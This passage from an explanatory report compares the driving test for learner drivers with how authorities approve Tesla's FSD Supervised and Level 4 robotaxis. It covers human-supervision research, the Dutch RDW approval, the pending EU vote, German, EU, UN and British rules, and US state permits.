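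Under this reasoning, a person who started the car and could control it is the driver, even if they don't touch the steering wheel or pedals for most of the trip. A German learner also steers without a licence, but commits no offence only because the law requires a qualified instructor in the next seat. The Swedish defendant had nobody beside him whom the court could have treated as the driver. A licensed friend would presumably still have been a passenger, because being able to drive does not make an ordinary passenger responsible for the car.

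The court did not have to decide how the case would have turned out with a Level 4 car that did the whole driving task. The man had a role in driving the car because a Level 2 system gives its user one. Someone who types a destination into a robotaxi is clearly a passenger.

The table compares the three supervisors. The entries for the instructor describe German law, and those for the owner describe FSD Supervised in Europe.

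| | Driving instructor | Safety driver | Car owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | About a year, with examinations | A company programme, sometimes with legal minimum requirements | Ordinary licence, a tutorial and two questions |
| Controls | Second set of pedals, and can reach the wheel | All controls, or only a stop button from the passenger seat | All controls |
| Legally the driver | Yes, while the learner has no licence | Usually, if behind the wheel | Yes |
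| Working time | At most 495 minutes of driving lessons a day | Employer's rules and general labour law | No limit |
| Also watching the road | The learner | Sometimes a colleague | Usually nobody |

Of the differences in the table, the one in working time is probably the easiest to remove. European lorry drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, whereas an owner may supervise a car from Hamburg to Munich without stopping. A driver assistance system already tracks how long it has been on, so it could require a break.

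### How well people supervise automation

Psychologists began to study this kind of watching during the Second World War, because radar operators were missing submarines on their screens. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report whenever it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. The double steps came roughly every two or three minutes, far more often than a modern driver assistance system makes a dangerous mistake.

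In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice any faults the system missed. They caught only about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it switched between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of them.

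The second experiment is encouraging for owners who do nothing but watch the road, but few people keep that up for long. Google found this around 2013 when it lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways under supervision. Cameras filmed some employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). The company dropped the product and concentrated on cars that need no supervisor.

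Carmakers now use reminders to try to keep drivers attentive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people as they got used to a Tesla with Autopilot. They drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings for inattention, about one every 5 km. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not pressing hard enough for the car to detect it, so the count overstates inattention. The most serious warnings became rarer after the first week, possibly because drivers paid more attention or only because they learned when to touch the wheel.

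The most worrying result comes from three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, which Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo published in the journal Human Factors in 2018. The drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large bag, and the system did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

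The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. This weakens the case for quizzes, since being told about the limits did not prevent the crashes, and for camera-based attention monitoring, since a camera can confirm only where the eyes point. One sentence of warning was probably too little to outweigh half an hour in which the system was always right. A driver who had first seen the system fail a few times on a track might have braked earlier, much as an instructor is ready to brake because learners often make mistakes.

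The experiments have limits. Mackworth's dial was duller than a city street, and a driver on a track may trust the staff not to arrange a real collision. Nobody has run the Volvo experiment with driving instructors, which would show how much a year of training and a habit of distrust help.

### When a better system is no safer

These findings matter because supervision and the system's quality depend on each other. If a system makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor sees fewer of them and pays less attention. A simple calculation shows the effect:

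distance between uncorrected faults = distance between faults ÷ share that the supervisor misses

Suppose a system makes a dangerous fault every 100 km and its supervisor misses one in 100. An uncorrected fault then happens every 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 km. The maker improves the software until it makes a dangerous fault only every 1,000 km, but the supervisor relaxes and now misses one in ten. An uncorrected fault still happens every 1,000 ÷ 0.1 = 10,000 km, so the better software has not made these faults any rarer.

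| Distance between faults | Supervisor misses | Distance between uncorrected faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 in 100 | 10,000 km |
| 1,000 km | 1 in 10 | 10,000 km |
| 1,000 km | 1 in 2 | 2,000 km |
| 10,000 km | every one | 10,000 km |
| 100,000 km | every one | 100,000 km |

The third row shows the most worrying case, in which the supervisor relaxes faster than the software improves and the better system leaves five times as many faults uncorrected as the worse one. The last two rows show that this problem has a limit, because a supervisor can't miss more than 100% of the faults. A system that makes a dangerous fault only every 100,000 km is safer in this calculation than the system in any other row, even with the owner asleep. The most dangerous systems are therefore likely to be the fairly good ones in the middle of the range.

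In the 1993 study, the effect raised the share of missed faults from about a fifth to about two-thirds, a little more than threefold. If the share rose by only that much when faults became ten times rarer, uncorrected faults would still fall by about two-thirds, which makes the worked example look pessimistic. But the volunteers knew they were in an experiment and met faults every few minutes. An owner who drives 30 km a day in a car with a fault every 1,000 km would wait about a month between faults, and no experiment has lasted long enough to measure how many people are still watching by then.

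The Queensland team, by contrast, had about five safety-critical events a day, which must have kept everyone alert. A later version that produced one event a month would be much better, but the team's record with the earlier version would not show how safely an ordinary owner would supervise the later one. To find this out, an authority has to measure the person and the system together, and do so again when the system improves.

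### What the comparison with a learner gets wrong

Supervised driving may not prepare a car to drive alone the way lessons prepare a learner because, as Sivak and Schoettle argued, practice alone does not necessarily improve a car. The Tesla in Queensland, for example, crossed the same small bridge for months and kept weaving.

Supervised driving can still improve the software indirectly if the company collects recordings of the moments when owners took over and its engineers use them to train the next version. But the company decides which mistakes to work on, and the improvement reaches every car at once, including those whose owners never had the problem. An owner who brakes at the same school zone every morning has no way of knowing whether anybody is working on the problem, whereas instructors can see whether their corrections had any effect.

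Updates also make the supervisor's experience go out of date. After some months, an owner knows which junctions the car handles badly and watches more closely there. A new version may fix those junctions but introduce a fault somewhere the owner has learned to relax. Instructors rarely face this problem, but a single update can cause it for 100,000 owners at once.

A sensible rule would require manufacturers to tell owners after each major update which situations the car handles differently, and to ask a few new questions about them before the system can be switched on again. Owners would probably find this annoying, but it could be much shorter than the first tutorial and would be more useful than asking again who is responsible.

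Learners also give more warning of their mistakes than driver assistance systems do. An instructor who sees a pupil grip the wheel, slow down for no reason or look the wrong way at a junction can get a foot ready over the brake. The flickering speed limit on the Tesla's display in Brussels was a useful clue to anyone looking at the screen, but the supervisor is supposed to be looking at the road. Systems could sound an alert when their uncertainty is high, if they can detect it, but their worst mistakes are likely to come when they register little uncertainty.

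Finally, an instructor decides when supervision should end. Under the draft ordinance, the instructor may take a learner to the practical test only after a successful mock test and must document the decision. The instructor has watched this learner for weeks and gains little from a failed test. An owner sees only one car and cannot tell whether a month without problems means that the system is good or that nothing difficult happened. The manufacturer sees the whole fleet but profits if supervision ends early. The draft also forbids an instructor to teach several learners on the road at once, which is relevant to plans to replace the person in the car with a remote supervisor for several vehicles.

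## Approving a system for supervised use

On 10 April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, became the first authority in the EU to let ordinary owners use FSD Supervised. It assessed the system as driver assistance under European vehicle rules and did not give the car a driving test. It therefore had to decide whether the car is safe with an attentive driver, not whether it drives well enough to drive unsupervised.

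### Regulation 171 and the way round it

Most Level 2 systems need approval under UN Regulation 171, which sets international rules for driver control assistance systems. BMW took this route with its iX3, as BMW Group's *smart safe symbiotic* announced, and its drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways. FSD Supervised does not comply with the regulation. Tesla explains that a neural network trained on human driving plans the car's path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, and it calls this incompatible with deterministic rules. The explanation is rather convenient, because a limit on what a car may do can apply to any software, however the software works. The five exemptions that Tesla requested are more informative:

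- On motorways, the car may start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually.
- It may do the same on all other roads.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive or is already showing a warning.
- It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
- In certain cases it may exceed the speed limit it has detected, to match the surrounding traffic.

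Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, lets a member state approve a new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the evidence shows at least equivalent safety. The approval is provisional and at first valid only in that country, though other member states may recognise it. The member state then asks the European Commission for permission covering the whole EU, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) puts the threshold for approval at 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population.

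Ford had already used Article 39 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's case was new because FSD Supervised also drives in cities.

If the committee votes yes, Article 40 of the same law requires the Commission to take immediate steps to adapt the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), therefore calls the vote a major policy decision. ETSC, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for road safety, objects that the committee meets in private and that outsiders have no formal way to contribute. The complaint seems fair, because a decision on Tesla's application could end up changing the rules for all manufacturers.

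### What the RDW tested and decided

In November 2025 Tesla asked its drivers on X to thank the RDW for agreeing to a schedule. The RDW asked them to stop because the messages took up customer service staff's time and would not affect the outcome. Under the schedule, Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements, but the approval came two months later.

By then the assessment had taken more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and many types of public road, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It completed more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. It also used data from 1.8 million km that test cars had driven in Europe with FSD Supervised, and compared these data with data from the latest Tesla models without the system. RDW staff checked how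 Tesla had collected its data, and RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

The latest Teslas are a demanding benchmark because they already have the crash-avoidance technology that EU law requires. A comparison with the average car on the road would have made FSD Supervised look better. But the RDW has not explained who drove the cars in each group. Tesla describes the drivers of its European test fleet as engineers, who probably supervise more carefully than owners do. If ordinary customers drove the comparison cars, some of the difference between the groups would come from the drivers rather than the software.

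Under the approval, the driver remains responsible and must always be in control. According to the RDW, the driver need not hold the wheel, but sensors check that they are watching the road and could take over at once. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, they temporarily cannot use the system. Tesla has to report monthly instead of yearly to the RDW, which can order measures if the reports reveal a problem.

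In April the RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its June explanation, published after critics had attacked Tesla's figures, the RDW called the system "at least as safe". The June wording is easier to defend and closer to the legal requirement of equivalent safety.

The June explanation also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system since April "without any relevant incidents". How impressive this is depends on what counts as relevant, which the RDW does not define. Drivers in Michigan would have had about 45 reported crashes over that distance, so having no crashes would be remarkable. If only fatal crashes count, the record is weak evidence of safety, since average American drivers would most likely have none over that distance either.

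### The evidence Tesla published

Tesla published eight studies in support of its system. The largest compare North American cars using FSD Supervised with Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. On roads other than motorways, Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system on, with the smallest reduction on local streets. Automatic emergency braking activated 74 to 84 per cent less often in North America, and 77 to 97 per cent less often in Europe.

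Tesla breaks these figures down by road type, but owners choose when to switch the system on. The company therefore describes the results as observational associations rather than causal estimates, a more cautious description than its advertising gives.

Two of the studies report test drives in Europe. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles (nearly 1.3 million km) in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.8 crashes per million miles, slightly more than the human rate in Michigan. The engineers could also take over whenever they saw trouble.

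Tesla's fixed-route drives in six European cities come closest to a driving test. The company recorded more than 230,000 encounters with things like traffic lights, roundabouts and crossings. It reports no safety-critical events and an overall pass rate above 99 per cent. The rate was 99.9 per cent for giving way to cyclists, 99.2 per cent for junctions and 98.9 per cent for roundabouts, or roughly 75 failures in 6,974 roundabout encounters.

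A pass rate of 99 per cent is less impressive over a whole drive. If a learner met 50 such situations in half an hour and handled each correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance of handling all 50 correctly would be about 60 per cent. This is not an estimate of how often the car would pass, because many of Tesla's failures may be hesitations that an examiner would record as minor faults. Tesla also chose the routes and repeated them, as Google did in Las Vegas, though Tesla covered far more ground.

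For the exemption on speed, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected moments in Europe when the car was exceeding the limit it had detected. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, it was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This supports the claim that the car keeps pace with other vehicles, though a driving examiner would not accept that as an excuse for speeding.

### The approval and the driving test, line by line

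The table sets the German requirements for a learner beside the nearest check on FSD Supervised.

| What a learner faces | Nearest check on FSD Supervised | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 minutes in traffic | Over 3,000 hours of testing and 1.8 million km of data | Far more |
| The weather and traffic of the day | Extreme weather, busy cities, many types of road | More |
| A route that the examiner picks | The RDW's own test runs, and Tesla's fixed routes | Partly similar |
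| Parking, reversing and hard braking | Track tests, without a published list of manoeuvres | Unclear |
| The driving tasks in the catalogue | Published results for roundabouts, junctions, crossings and cyclists | Partly covered |
| Keeping to the speed limit | A request for permission to exceed it | Weaker |
| Failing faults that end the test | A comparison with other Teslas | Different standard |
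| Observing the traffic | Cameras that watch the driver's eyes | Checks the person, not the car |
| Written feedback on faults | No published fault list | Missing |
| Two years on probation | Monthly reports to the RDW | Closer scrutiny |

The RDW's examination took 3,000 hours. Even if testers spent only a third of that time driving, at an average of 50 km/h, they covered 50,000 km, the length of 2,000 driving tests. That is more than enough to estimate how often the car makes a fault that would fail a driving test. The RDW has not published a count of such faults, if it made one, so nobody else can say how the car would have done by an examiner's standard.

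The difference in standards matters more than the difference in length. An examiner fails a learner for driving past a no-entry sign, regardless of whether anyone is harmed or how other learners drive. Article 39 requires the system to be about as safe as what the rules already permit, so a car that ignored many signs but rarely hit anything could do well in a comparison of crashes. Most of the faults that testers found near Brussels and Copenhagen are of this kind.

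Nothing published shows that the authority examined the people who would use the system either. An examiner would fail a learner who changed lanes without looking. Tesla found that when the car changed lanes, over 90 per cent of drivers looked at a mirror, a side window or the screen before it crossed the line. But they were driving Tesla's European engineering vehicles, and were the drivers most likely to look. Before the system went on sale, nobody could have tested how Dutch owners would behave after six months with it, which is a good argument for monthly reports and a provisional approval.

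### Objections from road-safety campaigners and parliament

ETSC wrote to the RDW six days after the approval. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) points out that the system seems to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171, which ETSC had already criticised. On 12 June, ETSC sent its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* to the transport ministers of nearly all member states. It argues that no public evidence supports the RDW's claim that correct use of the system benefits road safety, and that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. It also asks why ministers should adopt the system while American investigators are looking into how the American version handles red lights and when it fails to warn drivers.

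On the last point, the RDW answers that European cars use different software, so the versions "are not comparable one-to-one". That is a reasonable reply, but it also weakens Tesla's case. Most of Tesla's collision figures come from North America, so by the same reasoning they are weak evidence of how safe the European version is.

The figures had already been criticised. On 28 May Reuters published an investigation drawing on interviews with nine data labellers, a former Tesla engineer and eleven independent traffic specialists (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*). On 16 June De Hoop, an opposition MP, questioned Dutch transport minister Karremans about it (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen De Hoop*, official record).

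Karremans conceded that Tesla's figures were open to question and said that his own staff had told him so, but he insisted that the RDW had not relied on them. The RDW says it used and verified some Tesla data, so the two accounts are consistent only if that was other data, such as the recordings of Tesla's European test cars. When De Hoop asked whether anyone had independently verified the RDW's research, the minister replied that the RDW had done it independently. The RDW is independent of Tesla, but his reply did not address whether anyone outside the RDW had checked its work, and it seems that nobody had.

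Karremans refused to pause the approval or consult ETSC because he did not want to make a technical judgement political. He said he would look at what he could share with parliament, but he did not promise to share all of the data because some of it might be commercially sensitive. The RDW also gives commercial sensitivity as its reason for withholding details.

Confidentiality is normal in type approval, and most of the roughly 50,000 vehicle and component approvals the RDW issues each year attract little public interest. Confidentiality is harder to justify for a system that drives through cities among people who never agreed to use it. A learner who fails the German driving test gets a written account of the faults, and the RDW could similarly publish the number of interventions per 1,000 km and a list of the most common faults without revealing how the software works.

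### Germany's agreement with Tesla

The system did not launch in Germany in June 2026, despite announcements on some vendors' blogs that it would. By early December Germany had still not recognised the Dutch approval, but its government had begun to support the system in Brussels.

Germany's transport ministry (BMV) announced on 6 October, in *Aktueller Stand bei der Genehmigung eines Tesla-Assistenzsystems*, that transport minister Steffen Bilger was working for prompt approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system across Europe. *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD* (Herger, 2026) quotes Bilger as saying that he and Tesla had discussed technical questions and liability in September and quickly reached an agreement. Despite that title, Germany had agreed only to argue for the system at EU level. Bilger said Germany would look at what it could do alone if that effort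 failed, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

The agreement lets drivers set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 10 per cent and leaves them fully responsible. It also includes Tesla's offer to replace the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the ministry considered misleading, with Tesla Assisted Driving. ntv's *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend* (2026) reported that Tesla changed the name in Europe that month, for the second time.

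*Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Elon Musk took part in the talks himself, speaking to Bilger and state secretary Stefan Schnorr on 9 September. The ministry disclosed the conversation only in reply to a parliamentary question. German authorities had previously criticised letting the car exceed the speed limit. Vinzenz Glaser, a member of parliament for the Left Party, accused the minister of making policy for the super-rich. The conversation does not prove that anything improper happened, since ministries regularly talk to manufacturers, but the ministry has not published a technical reason for its change of position.

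Of the three points, the name is the clearest gain, because a driver who hears "assisted driving" is less likely to think that the car can manage alone. The cap on speeding is a compromise. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that drivers could set the earlier European version to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, and that the new setting returns to zero every time the car starts. In a 30 km/h zone, the maximum falls from 45 to 33 km/h. An examiner would still mark down a learner who deliberately drove at 33, and it is odd for an authority to approve a setting whose only purpose is to break a traffic rule.

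The cap also does not address the fault the Belgian testers found, in which the car adopted the wrong limit and sped without any such setting. If the system mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h road, a cap of 10 per cent still allows 55 km/h.

Tesla made two further changes in the autumn. Drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier.

### Twelve countries and a postponed vote

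Other governments recognised the approval before an EU decision. When ETSC wrote to ministers on 12 June, it left out Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania because they had already accepted the approval. Seven countries had recognised it by early October, and Italy's recognition in mid-November brought the total to twelve. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, describes Tesla as three votes short of the threshold. This assumes that every country that has recognised the approval will vote for it, which is likely but not certain. The count apparently includes the Netherlands.

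The population condition may be the harder one to meet. Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's people, so without its vote the supporters would need countries with about four-fifths of the remaining population. Bilger's support therefore matters far more to Tesla than recognition by several small states. Sweden and France were among the countries that had concerns in October, and speeding was one of the main obstacles.

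The committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. It set aside 25 minutes for the second discussion, on 6 October, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). The next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December, then to 15 December. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time.

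By 5 December, the EU had not decided. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the Commission was preparing a draft decision. In a letter that Jakobi describes, the Commission said that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary to remove safety concerns. A vote on 15 December might therefore concern a different version of the system from the one the RDW tested for 18 months, whereas a driving licence goes to the same person who took the test.

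A vote in favor would make the system legal in all 27 countries. Sources disagree about what would happen if the vote failed. Jakobi writes that the national approvals would lapse after six months, whereas the RDW said in 2025 that without a majority the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and other countries could continue to adopt it. Both could be right if a vote that falls short of a majority leaves the application open, while a formal refusal ends it.

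### Whether a responsible driver is enough

FSD Supervised would probably fail a driving test on many routes, but the RDW may still have been right to approve it. A driving test decides whether someone may drive without supervision, whereas a driver assistance system always has a licensed driver at the wheel who can correct it and is responsible for the result. Ordinary cruise control doesn't stop for red lights and would fail any driving test, but it is widely accepted.

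The German driving test considers a car with assistance systems together with its driver. WKO's slides for driving instructors, *Fahrerassistenzsysteme (FAS) in der praktischen Fahrerlaubnisprüfung* (2024), state that the person in the driver's seat is driving even when they neither steer nor touch the pedals. Tesla similarly argues that judging the system only by how it carries out manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design", because that design includes the driver, the monitoring and the warnings. On this view, the RDW approved the car and driver together, and the two may well drive better together than either would alone.

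The strongest objection is that being responsible for a car does not make a person notice its mistakes. Responsibility determines who pays the fine and, in Germany, helps determine who pays for the damage. According to an overview by the Bundestag's research service, the keeper is liable there without fault and the driver is liable for fault. Neither rule protects a cyclist in front of the car unless the driver brakes. Drivers using cruise control brake at red lights because they know that the system will not. A system that has stopped at hundreds of red lights gives its driver good reason to expect that it will stop at the next one, and drivers on test tracks have crashed because they trusted a reliable system.

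Tesla's third exemption request makes this worse. If the argument rests on an attentive driver, the car should do less when it detects that the driver is not attentive. Tesla asked for permission to start manoeuvres even then. It reports that 0.6 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America, about three million, came within seven seconds of a request to look at the road. Tesla presents this small share as a sign of how attentive its drivers are. It is also right that some manoeuvres cannot wait, such as leaving a lane that is about to end. But most lane changes can wait seven seconds, and there is little reason for a car to overtake a lorry just after a request to look at the road. The RDW's public explanations do not mention whether it granted this request.

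The best reply to the objection is the Dutch record since April, because it covers ordinary owners on ordinary roads. The RDW receives new data every month, so it can tell whether owners intervene in time, how often they miss a fault, and whether they become less attentive over time. Approving the system provisionally in one country to find out is defensible, but it is much harder to defend asking 26 other countries to adopt it when they cannot see the data on either faults or interventions.

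## Permitting a system to drive unsupervised

The RDW could approve FSD Supervised because a licensed driver remains responsible for correcting the car's mistakes. An authority that lets a system drive unsupervised can't rely on anyone in the car to do this. It has to judge how well the system drives, much as a driving examiner does, but it also has to settle questions that have little in common with a driving test: who answers for the system's offences, who helps a car that gets stuck, and what the car does when conditions go beyond its operational design domain.

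### Germany approves the car and the area separately

Germany has had a law for Level 4 vehicles since 2021, so robotaxis are already legal there in principle (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026). The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA) issues an operating permit for the vehicle model. An authority in the federal state then approves the operating area, which might be a single bus route or a whole city. This is fairly close to the provisional licence that Sivak and Schoettle described, since a car that may drive in one town needs another approval to drive in the next.

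The law also requires "technical supervision" by a person, usually in a control room, who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. The term is misleading because nobody has to watch the road continuously, so the car still drives unsupervised in the sense used here. The 2022 ordinance that implements the law required the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

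The law is unusually precise about cars that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance when a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid line. The car must stop in a safe state, propose a way past and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if it endangers nobody. This is a good solution to a problem that driving examiners find awkward, but without a working data connection and a quick reply, the stopped car also obstructs the street.

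The nearest German equivalent to a practical test for such a car took place in Berlin on 9 June 2026. The TÜV association ran a mock version of the drive that experts could use when an authority has to approve an operating area, using EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich. Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) called it a driving test for robotaxis. According to the press release *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität* (2026), nobody had tried such a method in real traffic before, and EDGAR drove safely. The drive was meant to try out the method, so it did not entitle EDGAR to anything. Testing on the streets of the operating area is sensible, though, because that is where a fault would matter.

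Before companies reach that stage, the KBA can permit test drives. In July 2026 it gave the Chinese company Momenta a nationwide permit for Level 4 tests in city traffic, according to *Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4* (2026).

### The EU's list of manoeuvres

EU law comes closer to a driving test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, and cars that park themselves. An authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, some on a track and some on the road, and cannot rely on simulation alone.

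| On the road | On a test track |
|---|---|
| Junctions with and without traffic lights | Keeping in lane for at least five minutes |
| Roundabouts | Changing lanes, including into occupied ones |
| Changing speed limits | Pedestrians, cyclists and objects in the lane |
| Traffic lights and police officers' signals | A car ahead that brakes hard to a standstill |
| Pedestrian and cyclist crossings | Vehicles that cut in |
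| Roadworks | An obstacle that appears when the car ahead swerves |
| Parking | Harmless objects, such as a manhole cover |

Most of the road column would be familiar to a learner driver. The regulation also forbids some excessive caution, so a car may not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole cover or keep blocking the road by stopping. The track tests include cyclists, unlike the Michigan scenarios. The minimum list has no level crossings, trams, stopped buses or overtaking, although the authority can ask for more scenarios. Scenarios outside the vehicle's operational design domain are skipped.

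The company declares the limits of its system, and the authority picks the speeds, distances and curves within them, which makes the tests harder to rehearse. However, the list of tests does not specify how many times the car must repeat each one. A car that misreads one speed sign in ten would pass a test with a single sign nine times out of ten, so the result depends heavily on how many times the authority chooses to repeat the test.

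The regulation also requires abilities that no learner driver has to show. The car must recognise when it is about to leave its domain. It must then make a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It must also detect its own faults and record events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions.

Under the scheme the European Commission introduced in 2022, companies may register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit with automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h. A cap on numbers works somewhat like probation, because it limits how much harm a bad system can do while people are still learning about it. Each member state can still regulate driverless traffic, so a robotaxi with EU approval would also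 need an approved operating area in Germany.

### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The other text is a global technical regulation under a treaty that also includes the United States, Canada and China. That treaty's signatories are expected to start adopting all or part of the regulation into national law, or to explain in writing why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

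Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date seems right for Regulation 185, because its treaty gives countries six months to object. It also fits the Dutch ministry's expectation that manufacturers could apply from about the start of 2027. So manufacturers probably could not yet get approval under the regulation in early December 2026.

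The rules require less of a driving test than the EU does. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, with a single clear-cut performance measure.

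For example, a company might claim that its car gives way at pedestrian crossings. It would support the claim with simulated crossings, track tests with dummies and recordings from the road, and explain why the simulator is reliable. It would then list what could still go wrong, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and show how the car limits the danger. The authority checks whether the argument is sound and audits how the company works. This approach can cover far more situations than any test drive, but the company writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence.

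China's industry ministry is preparing its own mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with stronger requirements for training users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

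### The careful and competent driver

Under the UN rules, an automated driving system has to match or exceed a competent human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads in Great Britain overall. The government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

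The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from British criminal law. Driving below that driver's standard is careless driving, and driving far below it is dangerous driving. Courts apply the standard to one piece of driving at a time. A magistrate deciding whether overtaking at a blind bend was careless does not consider how many kilometres the driver had covered without a crash.

An authority can also read the standard statistically, by comparing a fleet's crash rate with that of careful and competent drivers. The two readings can give opposite results. Waymo's cars did badly on the first reading when they passed stopped school buses in Austin, because a careful and competent driver would have stopped. They do well on the statistical reading, since the fleet has a far lower injury crash rate than human drivers. This comparison is hard to make, though, because nobody keeps separate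 crash figures for careful and competent drivers.

The British Act uses both readings to some extent. A vehicle satisfies its "self-driving test", which involves no examiner, if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so the Act tolerates some offences but sets no numerical limit. The EU regulation requires the system, without qualification, to comply with the country's traffic rules. It also compares overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar situations.

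Engineers have turned the standard into numbers for a few situations. UN Regulation 157, an older regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes guidance that models a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then increases to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

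If an automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h, the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and by 0.7 metres after that. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the other car cuts in 12 metres ahead and the system hits it, the system has done worse than the standard, but a collision after a cut-in at 6 metres would not count against it. This kind of calculation works well for cut-ins, but nobody has an equally simple one for creeping past a broken-down van.

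### American permits

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags but not whether a car gives way to pedestrians. The federal agency NHTSA can investigate a defect and demand a recall, but it does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. It is trying to reduce the burden on manufacturers. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency asked in January which standards were "vestigial", meaning they may no longer serve safety and may constrain innovation.

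States decide whether a driverless car may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. The company itself certifies that it has tested the car and is satisfied that it is safe, and no state official has to ride in it. Texas, which long had hardly any requirements, now also requires an authorisation, based mainly on the company's own statements.

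The table compares the regimes on the point that matters most for a driving test.

| Regime | Who gives permission | Drive in traffic before officials |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | KBA for the model, state authority for the area | Method tried out in Berlin in 2026 |
| EU rules | National type-approval authority | Yes, conducted or witnessed |
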